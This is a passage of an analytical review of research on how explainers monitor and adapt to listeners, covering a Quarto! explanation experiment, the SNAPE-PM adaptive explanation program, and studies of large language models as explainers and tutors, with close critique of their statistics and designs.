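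The result also depends on leaving out two people. They failed an attention check, an item that shows whether participants are reading the questions. With their answers included, the difference in enabledness is no longer significant (p = .111). The group sizes show that both had been in the linked group, where one or two very low scores could noticeably reduce an average taken over 35 people. (The statistics for this second analysis imply 107 listeners, although only 106 completed the experiment.)

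Leaving the two students out was reasonable, because researchers commonly exclude people who fail such checks, and Terfloth and colleagues found signs that the two had ticked answers in a pattern. They also reported both analyses, which let readers spot the problem. The analysis without the two is probably the better one, but a finding that disappears when two inattentive students are included is weak evidence for a general rule about explaining.

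### Linking, or just hearing enough of both sides?

Even if the gain is real, something other than linking may have caused it. The linked explanations were 71 per cent longer than the Architecture-focused ones, so their listeners had more time to learn. Terfloth and colleagues reply that the Relevance-focused explanations were about as long as the linked ones and brought no such benefit. That is a good argument that time alone didn't cause the gain, but the two focused groups may have done worse for different reasons.

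By a rough calculation that assumes an explainer's share of utterances on a topic matches the share of time, the Architecture group heard a little over three minutes about the parts and rules and about 15 seconds about strategy. The linked group also heard slightly more than three minutes about the parts and rules, plus nearly three minutes about strategy. The Relevance group heard almost five minutes about strategy but only about two and a quarter about the parts and rules. A player needs to know the rules and see the danger to choose a safe piece in a given position. The Architecture group may have heard too little about strategy and the Relevance group too little about the rules, while the linked group heard enough about both.

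The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it had no fourth group that heard both sides without any links, for instance all the rules followed by all the tips. The coding shows that the linked explainers covered both sides, but not how often they connected them. Coders could mark an utterance as both Architecture and Relevance, but they did so for only 0.2 per cent of what the linked explainers said, no more than in the other groups. That figure may miss some links, because coders worked with very short stretches of speech, so a link that ran over two phrases might have received one code for each.

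An older experiment gives better evidence that people act more skilfully when they can connect a mechanism to a goal. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to work a panel of switches and lights so that one light flashed. Half memorised ten procedures. The other half first read that the panel fired the phasers on the starship Enterprise and studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the power switch through a booster and two accumulators to the phasers, then learned the same procedures.

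The people who had studied the diagram followed a correct procedure in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent for the others. A week later the difference was smaller, at about 78 against 71 per cent, but the diagram group was still three times as likely to take a shortcut where one existed. They could see, for example, that if the booster's light stayed off, no energy would get any further and the remaining steps were pointless. In a second experiment, people worked out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the diagram reasoned from it and needed little more than the minimum time, while the others mostly used trial and error.

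Kieras and Bovair proposed that knowing how a device works helps people only when they can use that knowledge to infer what to do. By that standard, the shut-off temperature is worth mentioning to Mara because it lets her infer that turning the valve to 5 is pointless.

People don't always draw the inference, though. In one fault, the light for the main accumulator came on but the phasers didn't fire, so the phasers had to be broken. About 80 per cent of the people who had studied the diagram still tried the other accumulator. Listeners who are given only the mechanism may not work out its consequences, which is a reason for the explainer to connect the two explicitly.

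This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of linking, because the diagram group learned both a mechanism and a purpose, and the other group learned neither. Studying the description took 19 minutes on average, more than the 13 minutes it saved in learning the procedures. For a panel with ten procedures, the people who memorised them finished sooner, though they made more mistakes later.

### What the recordings of the conversations add

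Terfloth and colleagues also searched the recorded explanations for patterns, with no prior predictions. If linking helps, explanations that often switch between Architecture and Relevance might work better. They counted how often consecutive utterances switched from one to the other and found no significant relation to any test score.

Explainers in the linked group were told to treat both topics about equally, yet Architecture made up 81 per cent of what they said about the two in the first third of their explanations. Listeners whose explainers opened with even more Architecture scored neither better nor worse on enabledness (a correlation of 0.06), but with 33 listeners, only a strong relationship would have shown up.

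Terfloth and colleagues conclude that it matters whether an explainer connects how a thing works with what it is for in a meaningful way, but not which comes first or how often the explainer switches between them. That may be right, but nobody rated how meaningful the connections were. The results would be the same if listeners only needed to hear enough about each side and the connections made no difference.

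Explainers can evidently begin with something other than the parts when told to. In the recordings of the Relevance group, Architecture made up only 31 per cent of the explainers' talk on the two topics in the first third, and their listeners showed no measurable loss of comprehension. This makes it more likely that habit contributes to the usual opening, at least for a game as simple as Quarto!. Staying with the parts was harder for explainers in the Architecture group, whose share of Architecture talk fell from 96 per cent in the first third to 82 per cent in the last, despite their instructions.

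What listeners talked about depended on the explanation they heard. Across conversations, 49 per cent of listeners' utterances were about Architecture and 18 per cent about Relevance. Listeners in the Architecture group talked mainly about Architecture, while those in the other two groups divided their talk more evenly between the two. This difference did not appear in the first third of each conversation, but grew from then on. Terfloth and colleagues suggest that introducing Relevance changes how the listener takes part.

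A simpler account is that people respond to whatever the other person is talking about, and the Architecture group heard almost nothing about strategy. On either account, a listener who has heard only about pieces and rules may never mention strategy, and an explainer who waits for her to raise Relevance may wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about it.

### What a stronger test would need

No replication seems to have appeared. The project's publication list, Paderborn University's *TRR 318; TP A04*, includes the experiment as a 2026 working paper but no attempt to repeat it. The list also includes the experiment in which Terfloth and colleagues used confederates as listeners, but that one did not test learning.

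A repeat of the experiment would need more people. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 100 listeners in each group for a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a difference of 0.46, and more than 200 in each if the difference is closer to 0.3. They should also publish in advance the comparisons they plan to make and their rules for excluding people.

The test of enabledness needs more questions and harder ones, and having listeners play Quarto! would be better still. Participants could choose to play two rounds after the experiment, but the researchers did not use these games to measure understanding. A new study could have every listener play several games against a program of fixed strength and record how often they hand over a winning piece. A second session a week later, as in Kieras and Bovair's experiment, would show whether the benefit lasts.

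To find out whether linking itself helps, two groups should hear the same facts for the same length of time, but only one should hear how the facts connect. Coders would have to count the links to check that the explainers made them.

It would also help to include explainers who are given no instructions. With fillers excluded, Relevance made up 8 per cent of what explainers said in the new Architecture group and 47 per cent in the linked group. It made up about 31 per cent of the ordinary explanations that Terfloth and colleagues recorded in 2023, so the linked explanations may have worked better only than explanations that people rarely give.

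Untrained people might also find it difficult to link how a thing works with what it is for. Terfloth and colleagues cite a study by Frederik and colleagues in which even experienced teachers struggled to tell an artifact's structural properties from its functions. The explainers in Terfloth and colleagues' own study had a workshop and practice sessions first. Including a group of untrained explainers would show how many links people make without help, and whether training them to make more is worthwhile.

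## What happens when a program is built to explain this way?

Human explainers need a workshop before they can keep to a prescribed way of explaining, and even then they drift back to old habits. A program explains the way its designers specify, and they can disable one part of it without changing the rest. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026) reports a test with 199 people of SNAPE-PM, a program that keeps a partner model of its listener and uses it to choose what to say next. The work is part of TRR 318. SNAPE-PM is an AI system, but it explains the board game Quarto! rather than its own decisions.

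### The first version

Robrecht and Kopp presented an earlier version of the program in *SNAPE* (2023). It could introduce a fact about the game or go back over one, and the listener could respond only with a plus, a minus or silence. After a plus, the program set its estimate of the listener's understanding of that fact to 0.9. After a minus, it reset the estimate to its starting value. It also revised its estimates of the listener's expertise and attentiveness after each block of related facts.

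Robrecht and Kopp tested this version on three simulated listeners named after Harry Potter characters. When the program started with wrong estimates, such as by treating a beginner as an expert, feedback corrected most of the error within three or four blocks. But the formulas count any added detail as improving the listener's grasp of the original fact. In one sample explanation, the simulated Harry gave negative feedback when told that Quarto! has a game board, and the program later added that the board is wooden and stands on a table, which wouldn't help a confused person much.

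Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp (2023) then tested the program on people in *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations*. They compared a version that kept adapting during the explanation with one that adapted in a fixed way and one that did not adapt. Both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding. SNAPE-PM extends the program with a more detailed partner model, more ways of presenting a fact, and the ability to process typed questions.

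### One turn, step by step

SNAPE-PM shows each utterance in a speech bubble for five to eight seconds. The listener can click a positive or negative smiley, type a question or do nothing. Clicking into the text box pauses the explanation. A version of Gemma 3, a language model from Google DeepMind, identifies what kind of question the listener has typed and which fact it concerns, but plays no part in choosing what comes next.

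Suppose the program has just displayed the rule that your opponent picks your next piece, and the listener clicks the positive smiley.

The click first changes the knowledge graph, a network in which each fact links two things, such as "Quarto" and "board game". For each fact, the graph stores an estimate of how well this listener understands it, which a positive click raises and a negative click lowers. The graph also records each fact's complexity, from 1 to 3, and which other facts help a listener understand it. It groups the facts into blocks, such as the board or the pieces, which follow the rough outline that Fisher and colleagues found in human explanations.

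The click then goes to a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain quantities joined by probabilities, so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. This one is dynamic, which means that the estimates from one turn are the starting point for the next. It covers four features of the listener:

- Expertise is familiarity with board games in general. Positive feedback raises it.
- Cognitive load is how much of the listener's working memory the task is taking up. Slow typing with many deletions raises it, compared with the same person's average, and expertise lowers it.
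- Attentiveness corresponds to the two lower levels of feedback, contact and perception. Feedback of any kind raises it.
- Cooperativeness is the listener's willingness to show what they have understood and how they react to it. Typed contributions raise it.

Each feature can be low, medium or high, and the network gives every level a probability. In simplified form, the update for expertise is:

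new probability of a level ∝ probability of this feedback at that level × old probability of the level

The formula uses the sign ∝, "in proportion to", because the program afterwards scales the results so that they add up to 1. In an invented example, the probabilities of low, medium and high expertise before the click are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Listeners at those levels click the positive smiley with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.06, 0.16 and 0.18, and scaling gives 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. If low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, the click raises the average estimate of expertise from 0.50 to 0.65.

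### Choosing what to say and how

The program now chooses its next utterance using a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. The description lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every result, and a reward. The process is non-stationary because the program rebuilds it whenever the partner model changes.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose its next step. It simulates many possible continuations of the explanation, mostly along the branches that have gone well so far, and picks the step with the best expected total. Searching the whole explanation would take too long for a live conversation, so the program searches one block at a time.

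The program can provide a new fact, deepen one that the listener has not yet grasped, or answer a question. Each of these three actions has several "moves", which are different ways of putting the same content. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025), a preprint about the program, gives the formulas behind them. In the table, E, L and A are the estimates of expertise, load and attentiveness, each between 0 and 1. The complexity of the fact is c, and u is the estimate of how well the listener already understands it.

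| Move | Estimated understanding afterwards | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| State a new fact | 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E/c) | 1 |
| Introduce it by comparison with another game | 0.5 × (1 + E²/c) | 1 |
| Rephrase a known fact | u + (1 − u)/2 + 0.5E/c | (1 + A)/2 |
| Give an example | u + (1 − u)/2 + 0.5E/c | A |
| Add a detail | u + (1 − u)/2 + E²/c | (1 + A)/2 |
| Compare a known fact with another game | u + (1 − u)/2 + E²/c | A |
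| Answer an open question | u + 0.5(1 − u) | 1 |
| Answer "yes" or "no" | u + (1 − u)(1 − L) | 1 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question by paraphrasing it | u + (1 − u)L | 1 |

For new facts, the two formulas give the same result when E is 0.5, whatever the complexity. Above that, the comparison is better, but below it a plain statement is better, because a comparison with chess doesn't help someone who doesn't know chess. In the invented example, the listener's expertise started at 0.5. After the click, a plain statement of a simple new fact would bring estimated understanding to 0.66 and a comparison would bring it to 0.71, so a single click can make a comparison the better choice.

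The estimates for known facts look too high. If a listener with an expertise of 0.5 has heard a simple fact once, the table gives an understanding of 0.625. One successful rephrasing raises it to 1.06, on a scale that seems meant to stop at 1. The code presumably applies a limit, but the program would still treat the fact as fully understood after one mention and one rephrasing.

The rewards are all zero or negative, so the search looks for the route through the block with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for providing a fact is smaller when the listener already understands the facts it depends on. If the average understanding of those facts is 0.7, the reward is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Deepening a fact has a reward of −d − 1, where d is its distance in the graph from the last thing the program mentioned. The reward is −1 for going over the same fact again and −3 for returning to it from two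 steps away. Answering a question has a reward of 0.

If the program planned only one step ahead, it would always choose a new fact over rephrasing an earlier one. But it must stay in a block until the listener has grasped everything in it or asks to move on, and the longer it waits to rephrase, the further it may have to go back. By searching further ahead, it can determine whether rephrasing now would take less effort than doing so later.

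### What cognitive load changes

The estimated load, L, determines how much the program tries to convey at once. The listener's capacity is v = (1 − L) × 5. With a load of 0.6, capacity is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the program looks for unmentioned facts whose complexities add up to 2. It could combine two simple facts that are neighbours in the graph, such as that Quarto! has a strategy and that the strategy is complex, or offer one fact with a complexity of 2, such as that playing passively is a strategy. A load of 0.2 would raise capacity to 4.

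The 2026 article also states that the reward for an action increases with the listener's cognitive load and expertise. But it justifies this by saying that an expert with low load understands faster, which implies that the reward should decrease as load increases. This is probably an editing error. In the corresponding passage of the preprint, Robrecht and colleagues write that the increase in understanding depends on load and expertise.

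Even that version doesn't match the formulas very well. Load appears in none of the three reward formulas, and the estimates for new and deepened facts include expertise but not load. Load directly affects only capacity and the answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a listener asks whether Quarto! is a game for two. At a load of 0.2, a plain "yes" closes 80 per cent of the gap in understanding. At a load of 0.8, a paraphrase such as "Indeed, a game for two" closes 80 per cent. At 0.5, either answer closes only half. If the program always picks the better answer, it will predict something that is probably not what the designers intended, that a badly overloaded listener learns as much as a relaxed one and that someone in between learns least.

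In practice, a high load makes the program give less information at a time and answer with a paraphrase instead of just "yes". The load does not directly raise the reward.

Cooperativeness has a similar problem. According to the text, the program estimates a silent listener's understanding as higher if the listener is cooperative, since a cooperative person would have spoken up if lost. None of the printed decision formulas contains cooperativeness, so it may affect the choice only through its connection to attentiveness in the Bayesian network.

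### Simulated listeners

Before testing the program with real people, Robrecht and colleagues ran 140 explanations with each of five simulated listeners. Hermione gave frequent and mostly positive feedback, and explanations to her took 135 turns on average. Ron, who knew games well but often stayed silent, needed 173. Harry, who was often silent and otherwise mostly negative, needed 375, and Neville, who gave a lot of negative feedback and asked many questions, needed 482. At five to eight seconds of reading per turn, an average explanation to Neville would have taken a person 40 to 64 minutes. Human explainers in the Quarto! studies took five to eight minutes on average.

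The program treated the four listeners differently. It mostly gave Hermione and Ron new facts, and mostly went deeper into old ones with Harry and Neville. This confirms that the code responds to feedback, but because the researchers also wrote the listeners, the result is little evidence about whether the responses help anyone.

The fifth listener, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 turns. The program quickly lowered its estimate of her expertise when she stayed attentive but began to struggle, and raised it only slowly when she was inattentive but began to follow better. The program infers expertise from positive feedback because, in an earlier study, people who rated themselves as more expert tended to give more of it. As a result, it has trouble telling a quiet expert from a beginner.

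The simulations did not test load properly, because all the listeners produced the same mixture of fast and slow typing. Real people also provide less evidence of load than of any other feature, since only typing reveals it directly. In earlier research described in the preprint, people typed or said something substantive in at most about 10% of turns with an artificial explainer, compared with up to 60% with a human one.

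### The test with 199 people

Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues preregistered their study and ran it online with participants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A pilot had suggested that some people were using language models to complete online studies, so the researchers added two checks to catch them. In one, participants had to name the colour of a printed word, which a text-only model can't detect.

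The researchers divided the participants equally among three versions of the program. The version without adaptation stated each fact once, in a plain sentence, and gave listeners no way to respond. The knowledge-only version accepted clicks and questions and updated the knowledge graph, but kept the four features of the listener fixed. The full version updated both the graph and the features.

Afterwards the participants answered 32 questions, some about facts and others about what to do in a game situation. The researchers scored the answers for general and deep understanding. Nobody got the lowest or highest possible score for general understanding, and only a few did for deep understanding, so this test avoided the ceiling effect in Terfloth and colleagues' experiment.

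| Comparison | General understanding | Deep understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Full version and no adaptation | Full version higher (p = .028) | Full version higher (p = .036) |
| Knowledge-only and no adaptation | Not significant (p = .194) | Not significant (p = .238) |
| Full version and knowledge-only | Not significant | Not significant |

The explanation without adaptation always took 80 turns. The full version averaged 146 turns and the knowledge-only version 147, but length varied more between people with the full version (a standard deviation of 49 turns, against 37). Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues see such variation as a sign of successful adaptation. That would be right if the longer explanations went to the people who needed them, but the article includes no analysis of whether they did.

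The full version combined several facts in 6.5 per cent of its turns and the knowledge-only version in 5.7 per cent, a significant difference (p = .030). That is roughly one more combined utterance per explanation, so the capacity rule rarely led the program to say more than one thing at a time.

Participants also rated the explanation on 13 qualities. The three groups did not differ significantly across the whole questionnaire (p = .66), but they did on some individual ratings. Both adaptive versions scored higher than the non-adaptive version on adaptivity, the listener's control and how well the program understood language. The last two differences were almost inevitable, because people using the non-adaptive version couldn't type or click anything.

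Adaptation also had drawbacks. Participants found both adaptive versions less consistent than the plain one. They also rated the full version as less relevant (p = .030) and less structured (p = .046), although with 13 qualities to compare, one or two results this close to .05 could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, in how human-like, truthful, intentional or comprehensive they found the explanation, or in how well they thought the program expressed itself. Nor did they differ significantly in how well they felt they had understood the game, even though the full version's listeners had scored higher than the plain version's, so a designer who asked only for opinions would have missed that benefit.

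The researchers read the conversations and found a likely reason for some of the complaints. The program sometimes recognised a question correctly but explained something else first. This happened when the answer was complex and the listener had grasped few or none of the facts it depended on. A teacher might do the same but would probably say, "I'll come to that in a minute," whereas SNAPE-PM changed the subject without warning.

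### How much did the fuller partner model add?

The effect of tracking expertise, load, attentiveness and cooperativeness can be tested by comparing the full version with the knowledge-only version, and those two did not differ significantly. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues conclude that tracking these four features improves adaptation because only the full version did significantly better than the version without adaptation, but that result doesn't isolate what the four features add.

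We can roughly estimate the size of the advantage from the test statistics if we assume that the groups were equal in size and had a similar spread of scores. On general understanding, the full version's listeners scored about 0.46 standard deviations above those who had no adaptation, and the knowledge-only listeners scored about 0.32 above them. The figures for deep understanding were 0.44 and 0.31. The knowledge-only listeners therefore had about 70 per cent of the full version's advantage, without any updating of the four features.

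The remaining difference of about 0.14 standard deviations could be real, but groups of 66 are far too small to show it. For an 80% chance of a significant result with a difference this small, a study would need more than 800 people in each group. The data are compatible with a fuller model adding nothing or adding considerably more than 0.14.

The difference between the full version and one that adapts only to knowledge was about one turn in 147 and was not significant. Yet the article also describes the full version as more efficient and credits it with shortening the explanation.

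The knowledge-only version's fixed values also complicate the comparison. The researchers set expertise and cooperativeness to 0.75, and load and attentiveness to 0.5. An expertise of 0.75 is well above the point where the formulas favour comparisons with other games, so this version treated everyone as a fairly experienced player. By the designers' own reasoning, this would confuse beginners. If a larger study found the full version better, the reason might be that its estimates changed with the listener, or simply that 0.75 was a bad guess. Fixing each feature at the average for real listeners would help distinguish these explanations.

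### Adaptation, or simply more explanation?

The significant result, between the full version and no adaptation, is hard to attribute to adaptation alone because the two groups differed in much more than that. People with the full version could click, ask questions and pause, and they were given difficult facts again with examples and comparisons. The other group could only read, and was given everything once.

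The adaptive group also spent longer on the game. At five to eight seconds a turn, 80 turns take about 7 to 11 minutes and 146 turns take about 12 to 19, not counting pauses for typing. People might have learned just as much from a fixed explanation that repeated every important rule and gave them something to click.

Research on other systems makes this a serious possibility. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites evidence that interactive explanations can improve tested understanding while taking more time and lowering satisfaction. It also cites research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently produce better understanding than non-adaptive ones.

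A fairer control would show each listener an explanation the program had adapted to someone else. The listener would get as many repetitions and examples as that person did, but at the points where that person needed them. Nückles and colleagues used the same logic when they gave experts another layperson's ratings. The earlier 2023 comparison of continuous and fixed adaptation came closer to such a test, and its result for deep understanding gives some reason to expect a benefit.

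SNAPE-PM is well suited to experiments like these because a researcher can fix its value for the listener's attention and leave everything else running, which isn't possible with a human explainer. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues suggest using the program this way and have published the code.

### What clicks can and cannot reveal

A program can only work with the evidence it gets, however good its formulas are. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026), a proposal for explanations that change during use, warns that a system may not be able to observe enough at the time to infer understanding reliably. SNAPE-PM reminded people to respond after five turns without feedback. Reminders produce more data, but a click that follows one may reflect the reminder more than the listener's attention.

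Other computed partner models have the same difficulty. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, which explains the work plans of teams of robots and people, for example on a building site. COMPASS can't observe the user's attention and understanding directly, so it estimates them from feedback and the user's profile. It then chooses the tone, level of detail and format that a language model should use. A study with 32 people gave what Vázquez and colleagues call initial insights into how users perceive the results.

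SNAPE-PM's partner model also leaves out some of what human explainers consider. It doesn't estimate what the listener wants to know, so a listener who cares about strategy has to ask for more of it. The knowledge graph records how well someone understands each correct fact, but it cannot record a mistaken belief. A listener might read that her opponent picks her piece, assume this applies only to the first turn, and click the positive smiley. The program would then raise its estimate of how well she understands the rule, and perhaps begin to treat her as an expert, even though she has misunderstood it.

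Asking the listener what she would do on her second turn would expose the mistake, but SNAPE-PM cannot yet ask such questions. Robrecht and colleagues planned to add comprehension questions, and TRR 318's *Project A01* is now studying metacommunication, in which explainers talk about the explanation itself. With metacommunication, the program could at least tell a listener why it is postponing her question.

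## Do large language models monitor and adapt as human explainers do?

SNAPE-PM cannot yet generate a question such as "What would you do on your second turn?", but a large language model can, because it has been trained on huge amounts of text to reply to almost anything. Unless someone adds a separate partner model, though, its only evidence about the listener is the text of the conversation. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large language model would monitor and scaffold if simply told to.

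### A model with instructions to monitor

The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of 277. Each person chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, about the board game Quarto!, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. For about half the participants, the model's prompt (the instructions it receives before the conversation) said only to explain a topic. For the rest, a detailed prompt also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both without mentioning them.

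| Average | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the participant sent | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences in each of the model's replies | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Self-rated comprehension before the chat (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated comprehension after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |
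| Rating of how far the model adapted to and involved the participant (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the number of messages, the length of the replies and the final rating differed significantly between the two prompts. The detailed prompt shortened the model's replies from about 300 words to about 215, which is still long. Most of the extra messages came from chats about sleep, where the average rose from 6.9 to 9.4. In chats about black holes, the average fell slightly.

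With the detailed prompt, the model also tested what participants already knew more often, and asked more questions to check their understanding. Participants made more statements and did more explaining. These results rely on labels from a program that made many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases it found with the share of its labels that were right, was 0.48 out of 1 for types of utterance and 0.41 for explanation moves.

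More questions do not necessarily make an explanation better. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (Alshomary, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the source of the labelling method, found that "what" and "how" questions were more common in low-quality everyday explanations, while statements that informed or agreed were more common in good ones. Perhaps people ask more questions when an explanation is already failing. Similarly, participants in the Llama chats scored slightly higher on comprehension when the model explained more (a correlation of 0.17) and when they explained more themselves (0.16).

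The detailed prompt did not measurably improve understanding, but a study of this size could easily miss a benefit smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The largest difference in enabledness was for Quarto!, where the average rose from 59.6 to 66.1 per cent, but this was not significant with 46 people in each group. Fichtel and colleagues also noticed that the detailed prompt produced more high comprehension scores and more low ones. They take this as a sign that co-construction helped some people, but the low scores could just as well mean that it hindered others, and the overall spread was almost the same with both prompts.

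Participants rated the model with the detailed prompt as more attentive, even though they understood no more. Listeners understood more with SNAPE-PM but did not notice the benefit.

The study had no human explainers, so it can't show whether Llama monitored worse than a person would have. The human standard is not very high, since people who explained Quarto! rarely asked questions to check understanding.

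### What good and failed monitoring looked like

In one of the better chats, the model, which had the detailed prompt, was explaining black holes and asked whether stars that come too close are slowly pulled in or meet a more dramatic fate. The participant answered that the attraction would break the stars up and that their matter would join the disc around the black hole. The question hinted at the answer, but the participant still had to describe the process, which gave the model a chance to detect a mistake.

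The same prompt worked less well in a chat about Quarto!. The model asked the participant to think of a case where a player might place a piece that brought no immediate benefit. The participant replied, "I have another question, excuse me," and asked whether the player who hands over the pieces wins by forcing the opponent to place them in certain areas. The participant hadn't grasped the basic rule that players may put a piece on any empty square, and had to interrupt a question about subtle strategy to get help.

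One participant told the model with the basic prompt that they had never heard of black holes. The model sent a long reply, and three and a half minutes later the participant asked to take it "bit by bit". The model later offered a list of further topics, and the participant chose how big black holes can get. That choice was not evidence that they had understood the previous topic.

Fichtel and colleagues also checked whether the model simplified its language after participants signalled that they didn't understand. They could do this in only 14 chats, using an index based on sentence and word length. Replies about sleep became about 15 per cent easier to read and those about black holes 14 per cent easier, but those about Quarto! became 38 per cent harder. The results varied widely between chats. Readability is also a narrow measure of scaffolding, because Jonas didn't need shorter words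 to help Mara.

### Why the replies turned into monologues

Human explainers do most of the talking too, as the doctors did in the hospital consultations. But a parent could say "mhm" or interrupt a doctor mid-sentence. Someone using a chat model can react only after it has finished its 200 or 300 words, and typing a reaction takes more effort than nodding.

Some people may not object to a monologue even when it isn't helping. Before the main study, Fichtel and colleagues ran a trial with 28 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. One put up with long answers instead of asking for shorter ones, and another blamed themselves for not having learned the topic.

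Training also contributes. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models to help by answering directly, which conflicts with withholding an answer so that a student can work it out. The paper also cites research in which models were 16 times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to students on a university AI course in 2024 and 2025. The model had been told only to be a helpful assistant, not how to teach. It gave a complete solution in 55 per cent of replies and an explanation in another 40 per cent. It prompted the student to reason in 2 per cent.

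Students most often asked the model to write something else after it gave a complete solution, but most often gave it more context after it prompted them to reason. An explainer needs that kind of evidence for monitoring. The students' original requests also differed, so Lee and colleagues can't say that the prompts caused the difference in what students wrote next.

### Can models recognise good teaching?

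Recognising when an explainer is checking a listener's understanding is a different skill from checking it. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) created a way to study the first skill, using a series of *WIRED* magazine videos. In each video, an expert explains one topic to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. About half of the experts' turns were statements that gave information, so human experts also spend much of their time telling people things.

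In *Human and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues*, Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) doubled the collection to 130 conversations on 26 topics and called it ReWIRED. Four people with education degrees and classroom experience marked the passages in which someone performed one of nine teaching acts, such as finding out what the listener already knows, stating a fact or rule, comparing the topic with something else, or testing whether the listener has understood. The annotators judged that experts checked prior knowledge and paired rules with examples more often when the listener knew less.

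Anagnostopoulou and colleagues then had several models from 2024 label the same acts. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5, each given three examples, had average F1 scores between 42 and 76 per cent, depending partly on the required answer format. They were best at spotting statements of knowledge in all seven combinations of model and format, and worst at spotting tests of understanding, the act closest to monitoring, in four of them.

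Training on the labelled conversations helped a great deal. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 84 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini reached 99 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's score is surprising because the human experts agreed with one another only moderately (an agreement score of 0.44). Anagnostopoulou and colleagues attribute it to training on labels in which they had already settled the experts' disagreements. The model may therefore have learned how one team settles such disagreements, and could do worse on conversations from elsewhere.

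GPT-4o was more useful as a judge of whole conversations. Its ratings of how well an explainer checked prior knowledge or used examples varied with the listener's level in much the same way as the experts' ratings, while simple counts of teaching acts did not. But GPT-4o was judging finished transcripts, whereas an explainer has to decide what to do before knowing how the listener will respond.

### What has changed with newer models

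In early 2025, Borchers and Shou found in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* that Llama 3 and GPT-4o responded weakly to students' errors, and concluded that such models were unlikely to match the learning benefits of older tutoring software, in which experts write the rules for responding to each mistake.

A newer model has done better with real learners. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise writing equations for fences. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, and a second also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation and, after a mistake, a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about what they had done wrong. The fourth chatted with the same model, which asked guiding questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

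In a sample chat, a participant worked on a problem about fencing a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate in one side of length *x*. The participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The model asked what the equation would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave the full perimeter, 2*x* + 2*y*. When the model asked about the gate, the participant said "we don't need that side" and again removed a whole *x*. The model then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

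The model's questions revealed the participant's false belief about the gate, and its next question addressed that belief directly. Human tutors often fail at this kind of monitoring. Participants in this group corrected 131 of their 206 errors during the chats.

On harder versions of the practised problems, the group that got questions scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two groups that got explanations (p = .048), although Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would not improve learning. The group did no better on problems that called for other skills. The chats nearly doubled the practice time, from about 7 minutes to 13, yet participants found the session less frustrating. The personalised explanations had no detectable advantage over the standard one.

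We can't credit all of this to a better model. Gemini had the correct equation and could compare each answer with it, while Llama had to judge how well someone understood black holes from whatever they chose to type. The 2025 study also had only about an even chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.24. Because the questioned group practised for longer, a fixed series of simpler questions might have worked as well as questions tailored to each mistake. A fairer test of progress would repeat the 2025 study with a current model.

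### Choosing the next step and estimating what the learner knows

Other recent work separates two parts of the explainer's job: choosing what to teach next and working out what the learner already knows. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, tested only the first. In September 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, a list of mathematics tasks and told them which ones a learner had mastered. The models had to name every task the learner was ready for.

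With only descriptions of the tasks, the models gave exactly the right set 61.3 per cent of the time. When Steiner and Hochweber also told them which tasks depend on which, accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. Asking the models to work out the dependencies themselves barely helped (62.8 per cent). Some errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the right answer followed the order of one curriculum. Still, the results suggest that current models can choose a suitable next step if they are given an accurate account of the learner and of how the parts of the subject depend on one another. Steiner and Hochweber note that an ordinary program can compute the answer from the same information.

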